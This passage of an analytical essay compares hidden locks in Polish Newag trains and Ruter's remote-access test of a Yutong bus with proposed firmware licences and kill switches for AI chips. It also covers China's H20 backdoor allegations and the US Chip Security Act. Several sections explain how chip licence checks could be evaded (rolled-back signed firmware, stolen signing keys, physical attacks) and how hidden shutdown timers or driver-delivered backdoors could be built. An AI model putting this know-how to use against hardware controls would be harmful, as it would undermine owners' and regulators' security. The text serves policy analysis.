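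*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and the Dragon Sector team in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. The company wants almost six million złoty, or about €1.4 million.

The case depends partly on whether the team was allowed to convert the software back into a readable form. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful buyer may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the team only changed a stored value, so it corrected no error and had no need to read the code. This argument seems weak to me, because nobody outside Newag could have known which value to change without reading the code. Newag also argues that neither SPS nor the operator was a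 lawful holder of the software. That question is harder and depends on the contracts.

Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating the opposite complaint, that someone misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. Bilewicz (2024), then the acting national prosecutor, described the inquiry in a letter to the speaker of parliament.

Neither case seems to have produced a published ruling so far, and no court has yet decided who put the locks in the trains. The annual accounts of Newag (2026), signed on April 24, 2026, describe only a land dispute under court cases. That is weak evidence that the Warsaw suit has ended, because six million złoty may be too small a sum to report for a group that earned 432 million before tax in 2025.

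### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, has more than 100 buses from the Chinese maker Yutong, according to Fortune (2025). In 2025, Ruter took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a mine in Sandvika, near Oslo, where the rock blocked outside signals. According to Bus-News, the project was called "Lion Cage".

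Ruter tested whether the buses could send camera images abroad and whether their makers could interfere with them remotely. The cameras had no internet connection, but Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that Yutong uses for software updates and diagnostics. This connection reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

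The VDL bus cannot receive updates this way. Changing its software requires a physical connection, as ScandAsia reports.

Ruter does not describe any code in the Yutong bus meant to stop it, or any case of Yutong using the connection to stop a bus. The Danish transport agency Movia later pointed to newer findings from advisers at the University of South-Eastern Norway, who said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This may not contradict Ruter, which also says that nobody can drive its buses remotely. Cutting a bus's power is much simpler than steering it. Movia added that the concern applies to any vehicle with similar electronics, wherever it comes from.

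Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls. It also said it keeps European vehicle data in Frankfurt, which is relevant to the risk of spying but not to whether someone could stop a bus remotely.

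This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding that the connection reaches the battery and power controls. Yutong may be describing how it uses the connection, while Ruter examined what the connection makes possible. A rule that the operator must approve each update protects the operator only if the bus enforces it. If the rule is only company policy, Yutong or an intruder in the update system could break it. Ruter reports that experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and that the provider has since fixed them.

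Ruter's remedies don't depend on settling this disagreement. The bus has only one route from the outside world to its critical functions, so it is easy to isolate. Removing the SIM card cuts the connection completely, as MojaNorwegia points out, though the bus would then get no remote updates or diagnostics. Ruter is also developing firewalls that keep control local, and a way to delay incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. It plans stricter security requirements for future purchases and wants them in place before a new generation of buses arrives, whose more closely connected systems will be harder to isolate.

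### A lock and a channel

Ruter's testers would probably have missed the Polish locks. A train inside a mountain can't receive satellite signals, so it would never have met the workshop condition, and a short test wouldn't have triggered a lock that takes ten days. The testers might have noticed the modem on the one train that had it.

Reading the Yutong bus's code, as the Polish team did with the trains, would have shown whether that version contained a lock, but not whether the next update would add one. The VDL bus is safer in this respect because nobody can add a lock to it remotely, but it could have left the factory with one, or a technician with a laptop could install one.

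Ruter's test supports the claim that remote control of the bus is technically possible. The Polish evidence supports a much stronger claim, because the team found working locks in the code and trains had stopped when the locks' conditions were met. A channel for remote updates is poor evidence of bad intent, since any device that accepts such updates has one, but it is a good reason to take precautions. The strength of the allegations about Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, therefore depends on whether the accuser has found a lock or only a channel.

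### The same audit on an AI chip

The Polish team could read the trains' software after copying it. The code was undocumented and hard to follow, but no encryption kept the team out. The ability to read the code is the advantage that an AI chip's owner most clearly lacks, since Nvidia encrypts some of its firmware.

Physical access is less of a problem for a company that owns its chips, although a customer who rents them in the cloud has none. Access to an H100 is still less useful than access to a train's computer, because the chip's owner can change only the settings that Nvidia makes available. The Polish team could change the stored values that kept a train locked.

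Newag also wants to restrict physical access to trains, and recommended that the authorities require seals on important service and diagnostic connectors. It cited safety, and a careless change to a train's controls could be dangerous, but seals would also make an audit like this one harder.

The Polish trains had different software and came in for overhaul at different times, so some were still running when others had stopped, leaving working trains for comparison. An owner of AI chips may have thousands of them, but if every chip in a data centre had the same firmware with the same date condition, they would all stop together and leave no working chip there for comparison.

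Comparison also works only after a lock has been triggered. SPS could compare disabled trains with working ones, and it had a strong reason to pay for the investigation. An owner of AI chips with a dormant lock would have no disabled chips to compare and no strong reason to pay for an investigation.

Ruter's approach is easier to copy. Nvidia's customers install its drivers themselves, so they can already hold back an update, as Ruter plans to do. But an owner who holds back an encrypted update for a month learns nothing about its contents, except perhaps from other customers who installed it and had trouble.

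## A design for AI chip licences delivered by firmware

A government or chipmaker could add a lock openly, unlike the secret locks in the Polish trains, and tell owners what they must do to keep their chips running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the most detailed public plan for doing this to AI chips that customers already own. A firmware update would make each chip stop working unless it had an unused licence, a small signed file from a regulator that allows a fixed amount of use. The scheme is called Offline Licensing because the chip needs no network connection and its owner can load the file by hand.

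The idea came from two reports published in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed "operating licenses" that the maker or a regulator would renew periodically, much like the product keys that unlock paid software. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the other report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits the RAND report with dividing such a system into licences, meters that measure use, and throttling actions that limit an unlicensed chip. In RAND's version, a GPU whose licence had expired would fall to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Petrie's version instead stops the chip completely.

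### How the chip checks a licence

Each licence is a file that lists the chip it is for, the licence's serial number and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

Suppose chip 4127 has used licences up to number 11, and its owner loads licence 12, which allows 10^15 cycles. After secure boot, the firmware checks four things:

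- the licence is for chip 4127
- its serial number is higher than 11
- the allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one, for example, would fail)
- the signature matches both the contents and the regulator's public key

The same file would fail on chip 4128, and it would fail on chip 4127 the second time.

If the licence passes, the firmware records number 12 as used and adds 10^15 cycles to the chip's allowance. It reduces the allowance as the clock ticks. At zero, it halts the chip and looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip reports an error and does no more computing. Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions. One halted GPU could hold up a training job running on thousands of them.

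Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are a good measure of how long a chip has been in use. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, such as energy or the data it moves to and from memory, which might help a regulator limit particular kinds of work. Petrie's firmware only has to turn the whole chip on or off. He expects it to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise what the card was computing.

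### How long a licence lasts

Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists a normal clock speed of 1,125 MHz and a maximum of 1,755 MHz. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is close to the maximum, a licence for 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.8 days. At the normal speed it would last 10.3 days, but the chip would do less work each day.

A regulator would want short licences, because a chip keeps running until its current one is used up. But the chip also needs a permanent record of the licences it has used, and an owner can rewrite ordinary flash memory fairly easily. Petrie's safest option is to keep the record in spare fuses, which nobody can reset. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one, each licence must last about 18 days to cover a five-year life.

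| Spare fuse bits | Length of each licence | Clock cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 37 days | 5.4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 |
| 268 | 6.8 days | 1.0 × 10^15 |

(These figures assume that the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second for five years without a break.)

In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence whenever it is switched off. A chip that lost power once a week would use up 100 fuse bits in less than two years. It couldn't record another licence after that, so it would either stop working permanently or start accepting old licences again.

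Petrie also describes a version that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request. This avoids using up fuses, but the owner needs a new reply from the regulator after every restart.

With 18-day licences, a chip would halt about nine days on average after a regulator stopped issuing them, assuming its owner had no spare licences. That is fast enough to make smuggled chips a poor investment, but slow in an emergency. Owners who had saved up licences could keep their chips running longer, so Petrie suggests that before issuing more, regulators ask for an attestation report confirming that the chip has used its earlier ones.

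### Does the H100 have the necessary hardware?

The design needs three hardware features: a check that the maker signed the firmware, rollback protection, and permanent memory that the owner can't easily alter. As evidence that the H100 has them, Petrie cites a product brief for another version of the card, the H100 NVL. The brief lists secure boot with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation." Rollback protection needs a protected counter, so Petrie infers that the H100 also has protected memory.

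The inference is reasonable, but the brief attributes these features to the CEC, the separate security chip on the board, and describes them as protecting the firmware stored there. The counter might therefore be in the CEC rather than the GPU. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware at each start, so a licence check in that firmware would need its own rollback protection. As Petrie acknowledges, the brief also doesn't give the amount of free space in the protected memory. Identifying each chip is less of a problem, because every H100 already has a unique key in its fuses.

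The H100 also already tracks its arithmetic operations, data transfers and power use, according to the RAND report Ansari cites. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for enforcement against a determined owner, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging.

### The case for using firmware

Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a more robust version six. In the best case, new and already sold chips could have the licence check within a year, compared with two to four years for a more secure version built into new hardware. The firmware and hardware versions could use the same licence files, so a regulator could start with firmware and keep the same approval process when the more secure chips arrived.

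The licences would mainly help against theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would stop when its licence ran out, and a smuggler would have to keep submitting false applications to the regulator. If inspectors found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator could stop issuing licences for those chips and leave the rest running. CNAS also recommended early firmware licences as an extra precaution for chips that exporters already planned to send to places with a high risk of diversion.

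Chipmakers might also gain if governments let them sell licensed chips to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. An approved owner would load a file every week or two, which is much less intrusive than letting a regulator log in to the machines.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that require periodic authorisation, check their own location and connect only to approved chips. They say firmware updates could add such functions without "any physical redesign."

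Firmware could probably add the licence check to existing chips. The check consists of a few comparisons and a counter, and the H100 seems to have the circuits for both, though perhaps not enough protected memory. The claim is weaker for another idea from Hendrycks and colleagues, that a chip could lock itself when someone tampers with it. Firmware can't add a sensor to a finished chip, and they list seals and accelerometers as physical additions. They expect firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to provide perfect security.

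Petrie's one-year estimate remains untested, because no chipmaker seems to have announced an attempt. In April 2026, Ansari still classed both built-in off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", the category for plausible mechanisms that lack working prototypes.

### Weaknesses of the design

Petrie concedes that a firmware licence would be vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip, including its meter or halting mechanism. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A skilled technician who needed one working day per chip would take about 40 years to unlock 10,000 chips. But this protection disappears if an attacker can learn something from one chip that unlocks all the others.

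CNAS warns that chipmakers don't typically design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate physical protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly says that remote shutdown would probably require chips hardened during manufacture.

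Old firmware is another weakness. A chip will accept any version that its maker has signed and that its rollback counter still allows. One faulty release could therefore let owners avoid the licence check until they raised the counter. Owners who wanted to avoid the check would have no reason to raise it, so they could keep using the faulty release indefinitely. Nvidia made this kind of mistake with the mining limiter when it released a signed driver that lacked part of the limit.

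Someone could also steal the regulator's private key and write valid licences for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough. The maker's signing key would be even more useful to a thief, because it could approve firmware with no licence check. Attackers may not need a key at all if the chip checks signatures badly, as AMD's microcode flaw showed.

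The most basic difficulty is that an owner can refuse the update. Petrie would prefer a law that compels owners to install it. Failing that, governments could make installation a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty and doesn't apply for approval. The scheme would therefore mainly affect chips that went missing after the update, and few of those that smugglers already had.

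### Later proposals and existing licences

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) acknowledges that the firmware version has single points of failure and proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits across each new chip. Each circuit would control an essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data. It would start with an allowance of zero, generate a random number, and work only after receiving a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the logic around them. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

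A check built into the chip's permanent circuits would be much harder to attack than a firmware check, but nobody could add it to a chip already sold. The regulator's public key would also be in those circuits, so the maker couldn't change it in an update, and nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

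Others have proposed licensing for purposes other than export control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping dangerous training runs worldwide. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an AI agent vote with contributions on whether it keeps running, then issuing a signed licence for the computing it may use. The voting formula favours broad support over wealth, so five supporters who contribute 4 units each outweigh one opponent who contributes 36. Someone must still hold the key that signs the licence, even if the vote is fair. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the US Congress is considering a bill that would require a way to track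 the locations of advanced AI chips.

Companies already sell hardware and software that depend on licences. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to use certain functions of an Intel chip. Nvidia's software licensing system works in data centres with no outside connection, where an administrator downloads the licences elsewhere and uploads them by hand. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a way to restrict the use of an AI model with the security module of an Intel CPU, according to Wired (2024). These examples make the licence files and their delivery look practical, but none stops a whole AI accelerator, and none had to withstand a government that wanted to keep its chips running.

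### The same steps as a kill switch

If a chip needs a licence to do any work, a regulator could turn it off by declining to renew the licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls such a requirement "effectively a remote off-switch" and the only reliable kind, since an owner could block a stop command. Each licence applies to only one chip, so the regulator could shut down a single company's chips or a single rack of servers.

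CNAS argues that licences don't require secret monitoring or an insecure backdoor. That is true of the published designs, in which a chip can check a licence without revealing its owner's data. But the owner would still need someone else's permission to use the chip. Petrie's 2025 paper points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences would permanently disable the chips. Keeping backups in several places would reduce that risk, but it would also give thieves more opportunities to steal the keys.

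Hendrycks and colleagues compare chip licensing to the feature that lets someone deactivate a lost or stolen iPhone. The comparison works for theft, but a phone's owner normally asks for the lock, whereas the lock in a chip licence is meant to stop the chip's owner.

A buyer who knows a chip's licence terms can ask for a lower price, but someone who bought an H100 in 2023 had no such option. Nvidia avoided this problem with its mining limiter by applying it only to newly made cards, whereas the attraction of Petrie's design is that it can be applied to chips already sold.

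A hidden version could use the same hardware. Firmware could start with a large, undisclosed allowance and report an ordinary fault when the count reached zero, much as one of the Polish trains reported a failed compressor. The only safeguard is the signature check, which doesn't stop the maker or a government that can give the maker orders.

The regulator's powers depend on the chipmaker too. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so a new release could replace it with another key. A release could also change a rule requiring two thirds of the regulators to sign. Petrie argues that chipmakers shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid denying one for fear of bad publicity. Yet a chipmaker could overrule any decision by signing an update, and other governments would have to trust that it hadn't. Ansari considers the main objection to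 remote disablement political, for the related reason that many states won't accept that much leverage in one place.

Several safeguards would help an owner who had agreed to the scheme. Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chipmakers test the firmware, and that someone pay rewards for reported flaws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through chips, and recommends legal and procedural safeguards for every control. The obvious one would be a right of appeal, and the regulator would have to keep renewing licences until the appeal was over. Otherwise, an appeal that took six months would be little help to an owner whose chips stopped after 18 days.

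On today's chips, an owner who hasn't agreed can still decline the update. CNAS's longer-term design would remove that option by putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date.

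## The H20 dispute, US chip-tracking bills and Nvidia's location software

The H20 is a slower variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed in 2023 to stay within US limits on chip exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator told Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoors".

The hackers who examined the Polish trains found the code that had stopped the trains, but the H20's accusers offered no comparable evidence. They based their accusations on what American politicians wanted Nvidia's chips to do and what engineers consider possible.

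### The regulator's notice

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes an English text of the notice, in which the CAC refers to serious security issues in Nvidia's chips but doesn't describe any. The CAC said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking and location features. It also said that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting materials.

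Neither reason is evidence about the H20 in particular. Lawmakers usually ask for a feature because they think it is missing, and a mature technology may not have been installed anywhere. A proposal from 2025 also can't have influenced circuits that Nvidia designed in 2023, though Nvidia could still have acted on it through a firmware update. If the CAC's reasoning supports any suspicion, it is therefore about updates rather than the chip's hardware.

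Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. A spokesperson told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody "any means for remote access or control". Nvidia presumably meant nobody other than the owner, since an owner can change some of a GPU's settings remotely through the server's management controller.

China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials summon a company when they discover significant security risks, but the summons itself isn't a penalty. Geopolitechs put the largest fine Nvidia was likely to face at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Lost sales were a much bigger threat. In 2023 the CAC opened a formal security review of the American memory maker Micron. Micron failed it within two months, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued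 the summons. Geopolitechs thought Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, but expected a formal review to become more likely if the US kept pushing for location checks.

Nvidia probably could not have settled the matter with any submission. Design documents would describe the circuits and perhaps the firmware's intended behaviour. To rule out a hidden condition, the CAC would have needed the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that H20s in China were running firmware built from it.

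### A circuit in the power module

On August 10, 2025, Yuyuantiantan, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described several ways to build a backdoor into the H20 in *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips*. The piece argues that such backdoors are feasible but includes no results from testing an H20.

One alleged mechanism is an extra circuit in the chip's power management module. When the chip had run for a set time, or reached a set temperature or voltage, the circuit would cut the power or move the voltage into a range where the chip malfunctions. Yuyuantiantan gives the example of a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use.

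This is certainly feasible for someone who controls the design or the factory. A 21-bit counter can count the 1.8 million seconds in 500 hours. The circuit would also need a little permanent memory so that switching the chip off didn't reset the count.

The 500-hour example doesn't fit the H20's record, though. A chip in constant use reaches 500 hours in just under three weeks, and Chinese companies had been running H20s since 2024. If every H20 had a 500-hour limit, large numbers would have failed long before the post appeared, and their owners would have noticed. A limit of several years would fit the record, as would a timer that takes effect only when a second condition is met.

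Yuyuantiantan also quotes an expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin, who thought a hardware backdoor would be fairly easy to add during production but expensive. The expert considered software, alone or combined with hardware, the most flexible approach. That seems right to me, because a maker that can change the firmware has little reason to risk putting a suspicious circuit on hundreds of thousands of boards.

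This allegation is the easiest to check with a microscope, because power components usually have much larger features than a GPU die. A laboratory could compare the H20's power components with an H100's. Finding an unexplained counter connected to the circuit that cuts the power would be strong evidence for the allegation, while images from a random sample of boards that showed no such counter would be good evidence against it. China has capable laboratories and plenty of H20s it could destroy in testing, so the lack of microscope images in the post counts somewhat against this allegation.

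### A check in the start-up firmware

Yuyuantiantan next suggests that the H20's start-up firmware could be changed to check the chip's location or authorisation each time it starts. If the chip did not pass the check, it would fail to start, lose some advanced features or run more slowly. The post classes this as a hardware backdoor, although the change needs no added component.

The H20 is a Hopper chip like the H100 and presumably starts in much the same way, with firmware that only Nvidia can sign. An authorisation check would resemble the first step of Petrie's licensing design. A location check is less plausible at start-up, because the chip would have to contact something outside the server before the driver finished loading.

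Yuyuantiantan adds that Nvidia sells the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a function aimed at this model would do no "collateral damage". This would indeed make targeting easier, since a function in a chip sold worldwide would need some way to single out the Chinese ones. But the same is true of any product made for one market, including those with no hidden function.

Imaging the chip wouldn't reveal this kind of check. The best confirmation would be to find the condition in the firmware's code and show that an H20 running that firmware starts when the condition is met and doesn't start when it isn't. The Polish team had both kinds of evidence. An H20 that failed to start wouldn't be enough without the code, because chips also fail for ordinary reasons.

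Refuting the allegation is harder, since a chip that starts normally a thousand times may not have met the condition. Outside experts would have to review Nvidia's source code and confirm that it matches the signed firmware in use, and their conclusion would apply only to the version they reviewed.

### An instruction in a driver update

The post's remaining mechanism involves CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to run their programs on GPUs. Yuyuantiantan says more than four million developers depend on it. They have to update their software to get CUDA's latest features, and during a driver update the system might receive an instruction that activates a backdoor.

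This is the most feasible of the three mechanisms, and Yuyuantiantan arguably understates it. An update could install the whole function rather than activate something already in the chip, because Nvidia's driver carries the firmware for the GPU's main control processor. The driver has extensive privileges on the host computer, so a malicious one could read its files and send them over the network. The post also mentions recording keystrokes and capturing screens, which would matter on a desktop computer but hardly at all in a rack of AI servers.

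Yuyuantiantan doesn't identify any driver version that does this. Someone who suspected a particular release could check it for unexplained changes from the previous one and compare how the same chip behaves with each. Network logs might show data leaving the building. A clean result would again cover only that release, so the next one could raise the same suspicion.

According to Geopolitechs, China's Ministry of State Security publicly warned ten days before the summons that foreign chips might contain backdoors that their makers could control remotely. The ministry suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for sensitive work. It also recommended monitoring for abnormal traffic and updating operating systems regularly. Updates fix known security holes, but they are also the most convenient way for a distrusted supplier to gain access.

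### Closed data centres

A chip in a data centre with no outside connection can't receive a shutdown command, and any customer who feared one could disconnect the servers. This is a good objection to the post's claims about live tracking and data theft. It also weakens the allegation about drivers, but only until someone brings in an update on physical media and installs it.

Isolation doesn't affect the 500-hour timer, which, as Yuyuantiantan points out, relies on nothing external. It doesn't affect a condition planted in firmware either. It would also make such a shutdown harder to investigate, because engineers couldn't easily exchange information with the maker.

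The reply shows only that a disconnected chip could have a lock. Showing that the H20 has one requires evidence of the lock itself.

### American proposals as evidence

Much of Yuyuantiantan's post discusses *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS report that proposed operating licences for AI chips. The account lists licence locks, location checks against "landmark" servers, monitoring of how customers use their chips, and limits on connecting them into large clusters. It then cites CNAS's statement that AI chips from leading companies already have many of the necessary functions, some not yet activated.

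CNAS did make that point, but the functions it had in mind are mostly general security features, such as secure boot, that help any owner who wants protection from criminals' firmware. These features would make a licence lock easier to build, but CNAS wrote its report because it thought someone still had to build one.

The post also mentions CNAS's idea of relaxing export rules for companies that adopt such controls, and says this makes the US decision to allow H20 sales look suspicious. The US government may have made a secret bargain with Nvidia, but it also had ordinary reasons to allow the sales. Geopolitechs reports that US officials had publicly described the H20 as an old chip whose sale might slow Huawei's growth in China.

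Yuyuantiantan also makes some complaints unrelated to backdoors. The account says that the H20 has only about 20% of the H100's computing power and performs about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below China's energy-saving standard of 0.5. The post ends by reminding consumers that they can choose not to buy the chip. The energy figure is easy to check and is probably a better reason to avoid the H20 than the post's claims about shutdown circuits.

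### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia was facing pressure from the US and Chinese governments when it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on August 5, 2025. The statement was addressed as much to US policymakers as to Chinese customers. In it, Nvidia denied that its GPUs have kill switches and argued that they never should.

Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch is a security risk, because one stolen secret or one mistake could disable every chip that has it. The company points out that its GPUs are used in systems such as medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that companies have a duty to remove vulnerabilities, as the industry did in 2018 after researchers published the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Nvidia also argues that foreign customers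 would stop trusting American technology.

Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed to encrypt telephone calls and the US government announced in 1993. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, and investigators with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the devices, and the project collapsed.

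Nvidia cites Clipper as proof that backdoors create weaknesses and destroy trust. Yuyuantiantan also cites Clipper but concludes that the US government learned to install backdoors quietly, without public debate, though it gives no example of a chip where this happened. Clipper is only a partial precedent for either side, because it was a separate, publicly known chip that let the government decrypt calls, not switch telephones off. Blaze's discovery is more relevant to people who want controls on AI chips than to people who fear them, because it let users escape the control. Nvidia's mining limiter failed in a similar way.

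Nvidia rejects the comparison that supporters of chip controls often draw between a kill switch and the feature that lets someone lock or erase a lost phone. It says the phone feature is optional software that the user controls, while a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that the user couldn't remove. It likens such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

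### Where a signed update fits

A shutdown function in a signed firmware update could be removed by the next update, unlike a hardwired one. But the owner couldn't delete it without Nvidia's signature and might not know it was there, so it wouldn't be like the optional software on phones.

Nvidia's other test is whether the software is used with the customer's "knowledge and consent". An administrator who installs a new driver has consented to the installation, but if the driver contains encrypted firmware, they can't know what the firmware does beyond what Nvidia puts in the release notes. When Nvidia lifted its mining limit in 2022, the release notes didn't mention the change.

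The limiter doesn't fit neatly into Nvidia's distinction between optional and hardwired controls, because it was mainly software, yet owners weren't supposed to be able to turn it off. Nvidia did announce it, and slowing a card is far less serious than disabling it. But having shipped such a control, Nvidia can't treat those two categories as the only possibilities.

Nvidia's security argument applies partly to its own signing key, which is a similar single point of failure. Nvidia could reply that it needs the key to fix vulnerabilities, and that a ready-made kill switch would be more dangerous. I think this is correct, because a thief who stole the secret for a kill switch would only have to send the command, while a thief with the signing key would have to write working firmware and get customers to install it.

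In December 2025 Nvidia repeated its denial. The technology site Wccftech, citing Reuters, quotes the company as saying that no feature in its GPUs allows Nvidia or a remote actor to disable them. Nvidia was describing its chips as they were at the time, and a later firmware update could add such a feature without making the earlier statement false.

### The Chip Security Act

The American tracking proposals that worried the CAC have since come close to becoming law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to catch smugglers who move restricted AI chips to China through other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, which is quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

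Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, using techniques feasible when the act became law.

The bill defines the mechanism broadly, as either physical or enabled by software, firmware or hardware. Periodic inspections at the customer's site would count. According to Rehman, the Commerce Department would choose among about four options, including location checks based on signal delay. The department could therefore comply with the law without requiring any firmware changes, or it could tell chipmakers to add a location check through an update.

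This requirement is only about finding diverted chips. A chip that failed the check would keep working, and officials would have to follow up by other means, such as investigating the exporter or refusing further licences. (In this context a licence is a government's legal permission to export, not the signed file that a chip would check in Petrie's design.)

Rehman, who has no legal background, considers the bill too weak. "Periodic" inspections might give smugglers time to bring chips back or hide the evidence, so she would make inspections random or announce them at very short notice. She also thinks the deadlines are too long, and assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, lengthened them. Her objection to periodic inspections is strong, and it also supports checks in software or firmware, which can run every hour without a site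 visit.

### Foster's account and his plan for licences

The trade group has questioned whether chip tracking is feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative with a doctorate in physics and experience in chip design, disagrees. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately assured him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a summary by Newsroom America.

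This is one politician's account of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But his account is consistent with the software Nvidia already offered customers at the time, which could check a GPU's location. Industry groups may also mean something stricter by "feasible" than Foster does, such as a system that would work reliably on every exported chip against a determined smuggler.

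Foster's original plan, proposed in May 2025, was to track chips and to keep them from starting if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Yuyuantiantan describes the second goal as "remote shutdown" and says Foster was confident that the technology was ready.

The CAC's complaint had some basis, because an American legislator did want exported chips to stop working without permission and said it could be done. If Congress adopted that part of the plan, a future Nvidia chip could have an openly declared lock. But the CAC was wrong to treat the proposal as evidence that existing H20s already had a secret one.

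### Progress through Congress

The annual defence bill nearly always passes, so adding measures to it can help them if they might stall alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the bill, and that the Chinese government objected that US chip restrictions threatened global supply chains.

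The measures gained support in the autumn because of a scandal at Nvidia. News outlets reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under US investigation for smuggling GPUs into China. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, first signalled support for the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

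On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures in the text. Of the other two, one would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the other would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

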